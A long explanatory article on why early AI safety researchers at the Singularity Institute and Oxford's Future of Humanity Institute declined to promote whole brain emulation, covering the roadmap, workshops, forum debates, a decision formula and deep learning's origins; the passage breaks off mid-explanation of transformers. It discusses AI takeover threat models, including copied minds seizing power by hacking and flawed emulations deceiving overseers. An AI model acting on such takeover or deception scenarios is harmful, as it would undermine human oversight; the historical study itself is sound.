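# The early AI safety community's decision not to promote brain emulation, in retrospect

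## What was decided about brain emulation between 2008 and 2013, and by whom?

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a human brain into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would think, remember and behave much as the original person would. Followers of the idea call the resulting minds "uploads" or "ems". Nobody has emulated a human brain.

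Between 2008 and 2013, brain emulation became a practical question for a small circle of researchers who feared that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Most of them worked at or around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Reason magazine described the Singularity Institute's purpose as working out how to make super-smart AIs that are friendly to human beings. People at both organisations asked whether a copied human mind would be a safer first machine intelligence than one built from scratch, and most thought that it probably would. They also asked whether anyone should try to make emulation arrive sooner, and the Singularity Institute's group tentatively concluded that no one should.

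### What an emulation would be

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from the Oxford institute with the subtitle "A Roadmap", separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the inner chain of causes behind them. They give a strict version of the distinction, in which a system has a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, under inputs I, and produces outputs O through a function g:

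x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Suppose one system follows a rule f and a second follows a rule F. The second simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that had learned to write letters in someone's style would at best simulate that person.

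The strict version is hard to satisfy for chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow until the two histories no longer resemble each other. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a brain very plausibly does too. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest instead requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise a living brain already copes with. The copy may then diverge from the original, but only in ways the original might have changed by itself.

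Building a brain emulation takes three stages. In the first, technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces and scan them all finely enough to follow the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals), which can be 50 nanometres across or less. The experts the Oxford institute consulted mostly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In the second stage, software would correct distortions and fill gaps in the images, trace every cell, identify its type, find the synapses where neurons signal to one another, and estimate the numbers that describe how each part behaves. The result is a database of the brain's parts, which a computer runs as a model in the third stage. This requires a lot of memory and processing power, a reasonably realistic simulated body and perhaps a simulated world for the body to live in.

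Brain emulation was attractive largely because nobody would have to explain intelligence first. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an emulator needs complete low-level data and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. They add that researchers would still need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test whether a model works.

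The plan also assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, finer events stop mattering individually. A modeller might replace the full chemistry of a synapse with a simple description of its effect on signals. If no such level exists, they say, emulation is infeasible. The organisers of the Oxford workshop behind the roadmap informally polled the attendees, and most placed the necessary level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Two thought something coarser might do, and two suspected that the first emulations would have to model the states and positions of protein complexes.

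Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish levels of success. The levels start with a parts list and a complete scan, followed by a model that shows brain-like activity such as deep sleep, and then a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning. Emulating an individual is a higher level still, and would keep most of a particular person's memories and skills. The hope that emulations would be safe depends on reaching this level, because a model of a generic human brain would not have the character of anyone its makers had reason to trust.

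### Emulation and its rivals

Emulation was one of three routes by which the two institutes expected machines to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. The second was de novo AI, which engineers design or train without copying a brain. The third, neuromorphic AI, falls between the other two. Engineers learn some of the brain's principles and build a new system on them, without copying any individual. (Neuromorphic computer chips are a different matter.) A neuromorphic AI could have much of a brain's power without having any person's values.

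Work on brain emulation may also bring neuromorphic AI closer. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted this among the benefits, since engineers could use partial results for pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. Six years later Bostrom treated the same spillover as a reason for caution. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that emulation efforts would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before producing even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

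The whole discussion relied on an idea called differential technological development. Its advocates try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. Someone afraid of engineered viruses might fund better vaccines but not research on enhancing viruses. Even if emulation is safer than de novo AI, funding brain scanners makes sense on this principle only if the scanners speed up emulation more than they speed up the technologies people fear.

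### From the roadmap to the 2009 poll

The roadmap took no position on any of this. It grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. The organisers deliberately kept ethics, personal identity and social effects off the agenda because they thought such discussions would go better once people understood the brain more fully. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of reasons to take an interest in emulation included its value to neuroscience, the economic impact of copyable brains, the prospect of "digital immortality" and what it might reveal about the philosophy of mind, but not safer AI. They called the document a first draft and asked for experiments that could disprove its assumptions.

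The safety argument was circulating by the autumn of 2009, when the Singularity Institute held its annual Singularity Summit in New York. Reason magazine reported that about 900 people came, and linked Sandberg's talk there to the idea of building friendly AIs on top of uploaded human brains. In *Singularity Summit 09*, a blogger who had read Sandberg's account of the event described emulation and AGI as two "somewhat competing routes".

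In a conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (2011) reported an informal poll taken at a workshop connected with the Summit. The "vast majority" of participants believed emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. Her one sentence on the poll is the only evidence for it, and the abstract gives neither a head count nor the wording of the question. The respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject, so the poll shows little about what people outside this circle believed. It was also about which technology would be safer, so a respondent could choose emulation and still oppose funding it.

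Salamon then suggested three ways emulations might help. People could use what they know of human psychology to choose whom to copy and to design institutions that give the copies good incentives. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to supervise later, less human AIs. And fast-thinking researchers could do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might understand their AI designs more deeply and rely less on brute force.

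Some of this enthusiasm may not have been for emulation itself. A participant in a workshop after one of the Summits, probably this one, recalled that everyone there had wanted emulation to arrive before AGI. The participant had the definite impression that they wanted this mainly because they feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself very suddenly, and that optimism about emulations had little to do with it.

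### The Singularity Institute's verdict

The poll had blurred two claims: that a technology is the most likely route to survival, and that it is the best place to put extra effort. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, said he wanted to keep them apart because others kept merging them. When a member of the community's online forum argued in 2010 for pursuing emulation as a hedge against unfriendly AI, Shulman replied that people at both institutes agreed it would probably be better to have emulations before de novo AI, though he added that the agreement was unstable "in the face of further analysis". He thought it was much less clear whether speeding up emulation was the best use of the next dollar or hour. Work on scanning and neuroscience might produce powerful AI well before it produced an emulation, and the theory of safe AI might need a longer head start than the institutions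 for managing emulations.

Whether to accelerate brain emulation was still an open question in 2011. That year, Salamon presented joint work with Shulman in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, apparently at the same conference as the abstract. Salamon judged humanity's chances "probably better" with emulation than without it. Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience all contribute to emulation, but they also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon said that accelerating the work was "at least worth investigating".

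The investigation took place at a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit, and the Singularity Institute published a short report on it in 2012. The participants' collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. The deciding consideration was that doing so would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner. In the report, the Institute acknowledged "many shortcomings" in how the organisers had gathered opinions.

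The institute accepted that the reasoning behind its verdict on emulation also meant humanity should not hurry de novo AI. It referred readers to a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) on the "intelligence explosion", the chain of events by which human-level AI might rapidly lead to systems far beyond human ability. The institute did think some narrow topics within AI, such as decision theory, were worth advancing for safety. The verdict did not rule out similar exceptions within emulation research, and at least one forum member, Wei Dai, suspected that emulation offered more of them.

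Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, made the remark that later readers tend to remember. He was replying to a forum post called *Team may be chosen to receive $1.4 billion to simulate human brain*, about a European funding bid that became the Human Brain Project. He wrote that most of the institute "(and a few others)" had discussed the issue for more than ten hours and had "tentatively concluded" that progress on emulation should not be accelerated. The remark dates from December 2011 or later, because it links to an essay from that month. A reader took it to refer to the workshop, which is likely, but the institute also held a series of ten-hour strategy meetings one January around this time and had published almost none of its strategy work.

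The discussion lasted ten hours, which is short for an inquiry. One commenter pointed out that none of the participants appeared to be academic neuroscientists, and called the discussion "something of a black box" that outsiders could hardly improve on. The lack of neuroscientists is a serious problem because how easily partial knowledge of the brain turns into AI is largely a question about neuroscience. The 2007 Oxford workshop had included specialists but had not covered that question. The commenter proposed a more thorough discussion, but the proposal drew little interest.

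The group could decide only what to study, what to recommend and where to direct the few donors who listened to it. It had no say over neuroscience budgets, at a time when a single European consortium was competing for more than a billion dollars. "The decision not to promote brain emulation" is a fair name for what happened if it means that a small group looked into brain emulation briefly and declined to advocate it.

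### What Oxford thought

The Future of Humanity Institute never announced a common view. When the same commenter wrote to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher there, to ask for one, he answered on the forum that the institute's position was "by no means uniform". Colleagues disagreed about whether emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI, whether emulations would make friendly AI more likely, and whether it would be better for emulation or AI to come first. Armstrong thought that a working emulation would make friendly AI tremendously easier. For example, one could instruct an AI to do whatever a particular emulated person would advise after a thousand subjective years of reflection.

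Armstrong added that the more neurobiology people in the discussion knew, the harder they generally thought it would be to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation. This was one person's impression of a few colleagues. If it was accurate, a group without neuroscientists was likely to overestimate the danger of neuromorphic AI, which counted most heavily against emulation.

Armstrong had estimated in a private e-mail that the conflicting opinions at Oxford amounted to a "weak consensus towards WBE". The commenter compared this with the weak consensus against WBE at the Singularity Institute's workshop, and concluded that there was no strong case for pushing for or against it.

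Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and research associate at Oxford who had taken part in the 2007 workshop, did want to speed up brain emulation. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, the December 2011 essay that Muehlhauser linked to, Hanson weighed seven considerations and gave the most weight to two. The first was that emulations would make civilisation richer, and a richer civilisation survives most disasters better. The second was the order in which the necessary technologies mature. Hanson expected the change to be least disruptive if computing power came last, and most disruptive if cell modelling came last. Hanson therefore favoured hurrying cell modelling most, then scanning, and thought it would be useful for computing to wait a little. Hanson also thought it unlikely that a single machine would suddenly take over the world, and so gave little weight to that fear, which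 dominated discussion at the Singularity Institute.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later reached a similar view about the order of arrival by a different method. He simulated 100,000 possible histories of the technology, drawing at random from ranges of guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience. Society had plenty of warning when hardware arrived last, because emulations of smaller animals came first. If neuroscience was last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after years in which the field had seemed stuck. Sandberg stressed that the inputs were largely personal guesses.

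Opinion at Oxford may have shifted by then. In May 2014 the commenter who had written to Armstrong added a note after speaking to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the institute's academic project manager. Snyder-Beattie said there was a widespread consensus there for slowing progress on all artificial intelligence, and that people at the institute thought emulations could be less safe than an AI built on mathematical principles. Both this note and the earlier "weak consensus" are second-hand summaries by the same outsider, so the difference may reflect whom that person asked as much as any change of mind. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, falls somewhere between the two positions. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought that emulation probably lowered the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence.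 But a second transition might follow when de novo AI arrived, and Bostrom left the net effect unclear.

The Oxford institute had already done some work to promote emulation, whatever its members thought about doing so. In 2010, Shulman counted the roadmap and its workshop as work to accelerate the technology. The roadmap has lasted. In its report *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the nonprofit Foresight Institute said it knew of no significant or comprehensive evaluation of the field since 2008. It is hard to tell how much laboratory work the roadmap prompted, but for fifteen years anyone who wanted to attempt an emulation, or raise money for one, had a list of the missing parts from the same small community that had decided not to promote the technology.

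## Why did the Singularity Institute's group conclude against speeding it up?

The group that met after the 2011 Summit advised against speeding up brain emulation, although most people in its circle hoped emulation would arrive first. Its argument had four premises. First, an emulation would be a safer first machine intelligence than de novo AI. Second, research towards emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation. Third, neuromorphic AI would be no safer than other AI, and might be less safe. Fourth, the extra research would bring machine superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. In the workshop report this last premise is the "tiebreaker", which suggests that the other considerations were roughly balanced.

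### Why emulations looked safer

Salamon gave the fullest statement of the case for emulation in a 2011 talk, joint work with Shulman, which MIRI (2014) later released as a video and transcript. The talk begins with why any digital mind is dangerous. Its owners can copy it onto every suitable computer, so if enough hardware had accumulated before the software was ready, the world might go quickly from one such mind to billions. They can also run it on faster machines. Copies of a single mind may cooperate better than strangers do, and a mind as good at research as its designers can start designing its successor. Salamon thought that most ways of changing the world on that scale would kill us, and compared designing a powerful AI that would leave our arrangements in place to threading a needle.

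An emulation could be copied and sped up in the same way, but it would start out with a human being's goals. One forum member argued that an AI has only a tiny chance of turning out kind or cruel by luck, and that nearly all the danger comes from AIs that are indifferent to people and destroy them in pursuit of something else. On this argument, a copied human is more likely than an AI to be kind, but also more likely to be cruel, and much less likely to be indifferent. Since cruelty and indifference have similar consequences, the higher chance of kindness favours emulation.

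Another forum member thought developers would also be less able to save time by skimping on safety if they were building an emulation rather than an AI. A developer who skimps can still end up with a powerful AI, whereas an emulation that works at all will probably have motives close to the original person's. People could then do most of the remaining safety work in advance.

Salamon's most striking argument was about time. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with a lead like that reached emulation first, and had enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would experience four years as four thousand. They could spend that time designing safe AI. (At a hundred times human speed they would have four hundred years, which is still plenty.)

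Faster researchers would also find their computers relatively slower. Salamon cited "Moore's Law of Mad Science," a joke by Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Emulated researchers would speed up along with their machines, so the law would stop applying to them.

Salamon did not think that a world of emulations would last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so AGI would follow unless research stopped for good. The emulations might not stay human either. Although the brain looks like "spaghetti code" that nobody designed for easy improvement, experimenters could try many variations and instantly copy whichever worked. A tyrant could keep restoring a mind from a saved copy to prevent its goals from changing. A clan of copies of one person might take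 over economically or by hacking, and competition could gradually favour minds that had lost most of what people value.

Others on the forum raised similar objections. One said that humans have been trying to take over the world for millennia, and that no computer program has yet tried to do so out of malice. Another said that nobody could build an emulation to be provably safe from the start, as some at the institute hoped to do with AI. The reply was that an emulation might be harder to make perfectly safe but would probably be much easier to make fairly safe. This is plausible for a faithful copy of a well-chosen person, at least until somebody edits it. The first premise therefore depends on how faithful the copy is and on what its owners do with their lead.

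### Why the research might produce something else

Yudkowsky accepted that a faithful emulation of a specific person would give better odds than whatever AI was likely to come first. But according to a forum member's summary, he opposed pushing for emulation because advances in neuroscience and brain imaging were more likely to produce brain-inspired AI or poor emulations first. The same forum member summarized the argument as "airplanes before ornithopters". Engineers built fixed-wing aircraft before they could build a machine that flapped like a bird, and they needed only a partial understanding of flight to do it.

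Partial understanding might be enough for intelligence too. An engineer who discovers how the cortex learns can use the discovery without scanning anyone's memories. The engineer can also adapt it to digital hardware and combine it with existing machine-learning methods, so the system may need less computing power than a simulated brain. An emulation project can't use these shortcuts because it has to get every important part of the brain right, including the parts that make the copy a particular person but contribute nothing to intelligence.

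In Salamon's account, hardware was hard to influence and automation was already improving brain imaging, so the most likely bottleneck was computational neuroscience, the work of turning brain images into a running model. That made it the obvious place for more research money. But it is also where one would expect to find the principles that a neuromorphic AI needs. If so, funding the most useful work on emulation would also mean funding the work most likely to help people build neuromorphic AI.

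One reader of the workshop report did not see why neuromorphic AI should come before brain emulation. The reader said that scientists will certainly simulate single neurons before they emulate a brain, but that a simulated neuron is a long way from an intelligent machine. Going from simulated neurons to an AI might be as hard as going from transistors to an ordinary AI. Someone replied that neurons, unlike transistors, have already been adapted by evolution for building intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so engineers could probably simulate those parts long before the whole brain.

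The reply shows that neurons give an engineer a better start than transistors do, but not how much better. A simulated piece of the visual system might make a good camera without being close to general intelligence. Armstrong's impression from Oxford was that people who knew more neurobiology expected more difficulty here, which slightly supports the doubters. Another forum member guessed that even if faithful emulation was feasible, the chance that neuromorphic AI was also feasible might be only about one half. They reasoned that a collection of simulated neurons may do nothing intelligent unless its builders have a detailed scan or go through an impractical amount of trial and error.

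A sceptic of emulation research answered that this estimate left out bad emulations. A project with a poor scan or a flawed model might produce a generic human mind with nobody's memories, an artificial infant, a brain-damaged person who partly recovers, or something brain-like and insane. Any of these could arrive before a faithful copy, and all would lack the main safety advantage, the tested character of a chosen person. The forum member thought such minds might be too confused to deceive their overseers or improve themselves quickly, and so do little harm before better copies were ready.

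In 2023, as interest in emulation revived, the Foresight Institute recalled the worry that the neuroscience involved might advance AGI without helping safety, and said that no consensus had developed.

### Whether brain-like AI would be worse

It mattered whether emulations or neuromorphic AI came first because the institute's circle doubted that neuromorphic AI would be as safe. Their doubt rested on Yudkowsky's view, which he had argued for at length, that human values are complex and fragile. On this view, they have many parts, and a mind that lacked one or two of them might make a world that people would find worthless or horrible. Wei Dai applied the thesis to most approaches to AGI, including neuromorphic ones, but made an exception for emulations, which he described as "just faster humans with more dangerous tools". A faithful emulation would copy all of a person's values without anyone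 having to know what they are, but an engineer who borrows only the brain's learning method has to supply the goals some other way.

All this makes neuromorphic AI more dangerous than emulation. The claim that it is more dangerous than de novo AI also assumes that engineers can understand a designed system better than a brain-like one. Many people around the institute hoped to build AI on mathematical principles and prove that it would behave safely. One of them wrote that if any AI methods were to advance, he would prefer the more mathematical ones, and called neuromorphic AI "harder to wield". He compared it to a pistol that fires tactical nuclear weapons and has a one-in-six chance of firing in a random direction.

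His opponent in the debate, who did not share the fear, replied that future generations of biological humans are neither predictable nor controllable. He or she also expected simulated neurons to lead to a very gradual transition, because early brain simulations would run slowly and cost far more than a human worker. The sooner scientists learned to simulate cells, the weaker the computers available to run the simulations would be, leaving less room for a sudden jump. This last point is a good one and matches Hanson's advice to hurry cell modelling and let computing wait, but it concerns how fast a brain-like AI would gain power and doesn't show that its goals would be acceptable.

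The comparison with de novo AI therefore depended on the hope that people could build an AI they could prove safe. If most de novo AI was going to be opaque anyway, neuromorphic AI might be no worse, and a push for brain emulation would do little harm by leading to neuromorphic AI instead.

### The tiebreaker

Finally, the participants judged that work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner. They also thought that, other things being equal, its earlier arrival would make a good outcome less likely.

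The words "if anything" make sense once one thinks of the routes as a race. Suppose emulation would lead to superintelligence at time T_E, neuromorphic AI at T_N and other AI at T_D. The world gets superintelligence at the earliest of the three:

T = min(T_E, T_N, T_D)

Promoting emulation could bring T_E or T_N forward, which would make T earlier or leave it unchanged. It could make T later only if it drew people and money away from the leading route. This holds whatever the answers on leakage and safety, so a group could agree on it even if its members disagreed about those questions.

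In 2011 very few people worked on AI safety, and those who did thought that much of the theory had not been started. According to the forum member's summary, Yudkowsky argued that a shorter wait would leave less time for safety efforts to grow and for people to find out which route was worth promoting. Shulman had raised a related concern in 2010, that a theory of safe AI might need a long head start.

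The participants were pessimistic. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, whether or not its builders had designed it to be friendly. Dai and another forum member thought this far too hopeful, and Dai wondered whether the participants had counted partial successes, such as an AI that filled the universe with simple pleasure. The figure summarizes guesses collected by a procedure whose faults the institute admitted, and it is mainly useful for showing how the group saw the choice. With odds that low, the participants had strong reasons both to look for another route and to value every extra year before AI arrived.

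### The choice as a sum

The workshop's reasoning fits into a short formula. Let S be the chance that things go well if a given route comes first, and let ΔP be the change that a push makes in the chance that this route comes first. The subscripts E, N and D stand for emulation, neuromorphic AI and other de novo AI. Let C be the cost of having less time to prepare. The change in the chance of a good future is then

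ΔV = (ΔP_E × S_E) + (ΔP_N × S_N) + (ΔP_D × S_D) − C

If one of these routes will eventually come first, the three changes in probability add up to zero, since any increase for one route must be matched by a decrease among the others. Emulations would probably go on to build AGI, so S_E has to cover that step as well as the arrival of the emulations.

Here is an illustrative example. The 14% is the workshop's figure, and the other numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together.

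| Route that comes first | Chance it goes well | Change caused by the push | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 40% | +2 points | +0.8 points |
| Neuromorphic AI | 10% | +8 points | +0.8 points |
| Other de novo AI | 14% | −10 points | −1.4 points |
| Total before the cost of lost time | | 0 | +0.2 points |

In this example, emulation is almost three times as safe as ordinary AI, but pushing for it raises the chance of success by only a fifth of a percentage point, because four-fifths of the push's effect goes to neuromorphic AI. The push also loses time. If that reduces the chance of success by even one point, a modest reduction of about a fourteenth of the chance on the ordinary route, the net result is a loss of 0.8 points.

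Small changes in the guesses reverse the answer. If neuromorphic AI has a 5% chance of going well instead of 10%, the push does harm even before subtracting anything for lost time. If it is as safe as other AI, at 14%, the gain before that subtraction rises to about 0.5 points. The most important number is the share of the push that reaches emulation. Using the success chances in the table and ignoring lost time, the push breaks even if about 13% of the shift goes to emulation. If lost time counts as a one-point loss, the required share rises to about 47%. The group believed that most of the shift would go to neuromorphic AI.

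A bigger budget would not obviously help, because doubling the shift would double the gain but might also double the lost time. A better project would have to raise the gain relative to the lost time, for instance by advancing something that emulation needs but neuromorphic AI does not.

### Was there a safer part of the work?

Brain scanning looked like such a project. In late 2011 a forum member asked whether safety-minded people could advance imaging fast enough that excellent scans would be ready before anyone knew how to simulate neurons. Once simulation became possible, nobody would need to settle for a poor emulation. A scan alone also reveals less about how thinking works than a theory of the cortex does.

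A sceptic who knew the thinking at both institutes agreed that imaging was the most attractive of the three inputs to push, but still advised against pushing any of them. Better imaging would become public and help every project, careful or not. A careful team would have to wait for faithful copies while its rivals went ahead with something cruder, and the sceptic thought this was probably unavoidable without an enormous willingness to hold back. A library of finished scans might also make the change more sudden, because the first group to solve the neuroscience could use them at once. If scanning came last, it would require a large industrial effort that other countries and companies could see coming and negotiate over.

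The forum member reasonably replied that careful projects need good scans more than careless ones do, so better scans should help them more. The size of that advantage depends on whether brain-inspired AI needs detailed scans at all. When asked how much thought people at the two institutes had given such questions, the sceptic said "a number of person-months, but not person-years". That is much more than the ten-hour discussion Muehlhauser mentioned, but still very little for a choice among whole fields of research.

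### If time is so valuable, why work on AI at all?

The institute conceded, when Dai raised the point, that its argument from timing was equally a reason not to hurry de novo AI. This removed an inconsistency but showed that the tiebreaker had little to do with brains. The argument applies to anything that brings superintelligence closer, which some of the institute's own work might do. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI. The institute's defenders answered that an AI with a faulty decision theory might still work, but an AI that people could trust with great power ought to have a correct one. The work also attracted talented people to AI safety. Better brain scanners offered no comparable benefit specific to safety.

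The forum member who favoured imaging thought the institute was holding emulation to a stricter standard than its own work on decision theory. Suppose that work made safe AI ten times as likely and dangerous AI only 1.1 times as likely. If safe AI had started with a chance of one in a thousand and dangerous AI with a chance of one in two, the work would raise the chance of safe AI by 0.9 percentage points and the chance of dangerous AI by 5. Conversely, imaging might help careful projects only slightly more than careless ones and still be worth funding. The sceptic replied that most people thought decision theory was a very small part of what an AGI needs, so the 1.1 was too high. Both sides were guessing at the numbers, but the objection was sound, because the institute had not applied the reasoning it used to reject emulation research as strictly to its own programme.

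Dai saw three strategies left after the workshop: looking for emulation research that contributes little to neuromorphic AI, looking for AI research that favours safe designs, and trying to make people more intelligent. He was pessimistic about the second because the only topics in it that seemed clearly harmless to him were ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress, and neither can use much funding.

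### Would the emulations use their time well?

Dai also argued with another forum member about whether winning the race to emulation would help as much as people supposed. The other member thought emulation would speed up everyone. Safety researchers would get thousands of subjective years, but so would the people building dangerous AI, and the balance would stay about the same unless the safety researchers controlled most of the emulations. Such control seemed no more likely than solving the problem of safe AI beforehand.

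Dai replied that a race to emulation would be fairer than a direct race to AI. Safe AI is much harder to build than dangerous AI, so in a direct race the careful side needs a large advantage in people and computing power. In a race to emulation, both sides are trying to build the same thing, so a small lead may be enough. Dai also argued that the winner would have little reason to rush on to AGI, since control of the emulations would already give them most of what they wanted. The other member answered that the winner might rush anyway, out of "natural stupidity".

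This disagreement is about S_E in the formula. Salamon's four thousand years are very valuable if one careful project holds a secure lead, but of little value if ten rival projects reach emulation in the same year.

Hanson's *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* challenges the tiebreaker more directly. Hanson observes that people who fear a single AI will suddenly take over want to delay AI, including emulations, until somebody can prove in advance that such an AI is controllable. But if no such proof is possible, waiting achieves nothing, and people will have to control AIs as they go along. That should be easier when the controllers are numerous and fast compared with the AI, as emulations could be. An early start on emulation might then improve the odds, and C would become a benefit instead of a drawback. Hanson gave the point less weight because a sudden takeover seemed unlikely to him. He also thought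 that the "great filter", the idea that something keeps nearly all lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space, raised the estimated risk of disasters that leave the universe empty but did little to raise the risk from AI. The institute's group took a takeover much more seriously, so it had more reason than Hanson to ask what would follow if nobody ever found a proof.

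### The premises that later events could test

Written as claims about the world, the group's argument comes to six propositions.

1. A faithful emulation keeps the values and judgement of the person copied, and goes on doing so when its owners copy it, speed it up or alter it.
2. Partial knowledge of the brain is enough to build powerful AI, so brain research yields neuromorphic AI before it yields an emulation.
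3. AI built on the brain's principles is no easier to control than AI built in other ways, and may be harder.
4. Extra money for scanning, brain mapping or cell modelling makes machine superintelligence arrive noticeably sooner. This is false if de novo AI is far enough ahead to arrive first whatever happens in neuroscience.
5. Additional years before superintelligence improve the odds, because work on safety gains more from them than work on dangerous AI does.
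6. A push on emulation that a small community could afford or persuade others to fund would be too weak, or would leak too much, to put emulation first.

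## What does deep learning's success say about their reasoning?

De novo AI, which is built without scanning a brain, is winning through deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. In November 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced that he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the company's model, Claude. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky* (Business Times, 2026), an article about a hedge fund, mentions the announcement in passing. Claude and its rivals also write software and do a growing part of the research behind their successors. They are large language models, neural networks with a huge number of adjustable connections, and engineers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns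 a reward, then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

The Singularity Institute's group expected emulation to lose the race to AI, and so far it has. But the group also feared that brain research would supply AI's decisive ideas, and the forecast can be right even if that fear was wrong.

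Funding brain research in 2011 could only have sped up discoveries that nobody had yet made. If deep learning relies on facts about the brain that were in textbooks by 1970, then holding back brain research could not have delayed it. This argument applies even if deep learning counts as neuromorphic AI because its networks have "neurons". On that broad definition, the fear came true before the workshop met.

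### What engineers took from the brain

The artificial neuron is the oldest loan. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when enough of its inputs are active, and they showed that networks of such cells can carry out logical operations. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, added learning in 1958 with the perceptron, which adjusted the strength of its connections from experience. A unit in a modern network still does roughly the same thing. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results along with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function φ:

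y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A living neuron sends spikes spread out in time, does some of its computing in its branches, and changes its behaviour in response to chemicals such as dopamine. The equation for an artificial neuron leaves out almost all of this.

Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images, are the clearest case of deep learning borrowing from neuroscience. From 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. "Simple" cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while "complex" cells responded to such an edge across a range of positions. Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 network, the neocognitron, imitated this arrangement by alternating layers of the two types. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related design to read handwritten digits. Their network applies the same small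 set of weights across the whole image, so it can detect a feature anywhere after learning it in one place. This was already a departure from biology, since the cortex has no known way of sharing weights like this.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a large convolutional network in ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from the network's top five guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Many people date the deep learning boom to that result, which came half a century after the recordings from cats.

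Reward-prediction learning has a more tangled history. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns in proportion to its surprise, the gap between what it expected and what it got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that unfold over time, and in 1988 Sutton set out the general method, temporal-difference learning. Let V(s) be the total reward a learner expects from situation s onwards. When it collects a reward r and moves to a new situation s′, its error is

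δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then nudges V(s) in the direction of δ. Nine years later Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as if they were signalling this error. The idea had therefore travelled from animal psychology to computer science and only then to the brain. Neuroscientists needed the algorithm to make sense of their recordings, whereas engineers had managed without the recordings.

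A 2017 review by Demis Hassabis and colleagues, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, gives the study of the brain more credit, including for ideas about attention and several kinds of memory. They worked at DeepMind, which Hassabis, who had trained as a neuroscientist, co-founded, and they wanted the exchange between the two fields to continue. Their examples are real, but a resemblance between an algorithm and a brain process doesn't show that the brain process inspired the algorithm.

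### What came from elsewhere

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each of a network's weights, which can number in the millions, contributes to an error. It works backwards from the output, computing how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Training then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying technique in 1970 as a method for tracking rounding errors. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way can discover useful internal features. Rumelhart and Hinton cared a great deal about how minds work, yet the three conceded in the same paper that their procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible account of how brains learn.

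The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of machine translation. Earlier translation networks had read a sentence one word at a time, which left much of the hardware idle. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google replaced this with a design that handles all the words at once. For each word (strictly, each fragment of text) the network computes a "query", a "key" and a "value", each of them a list of numbers. It compares every query with every key to decide how relevant one word is to another, and blends the values accordingly:

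Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

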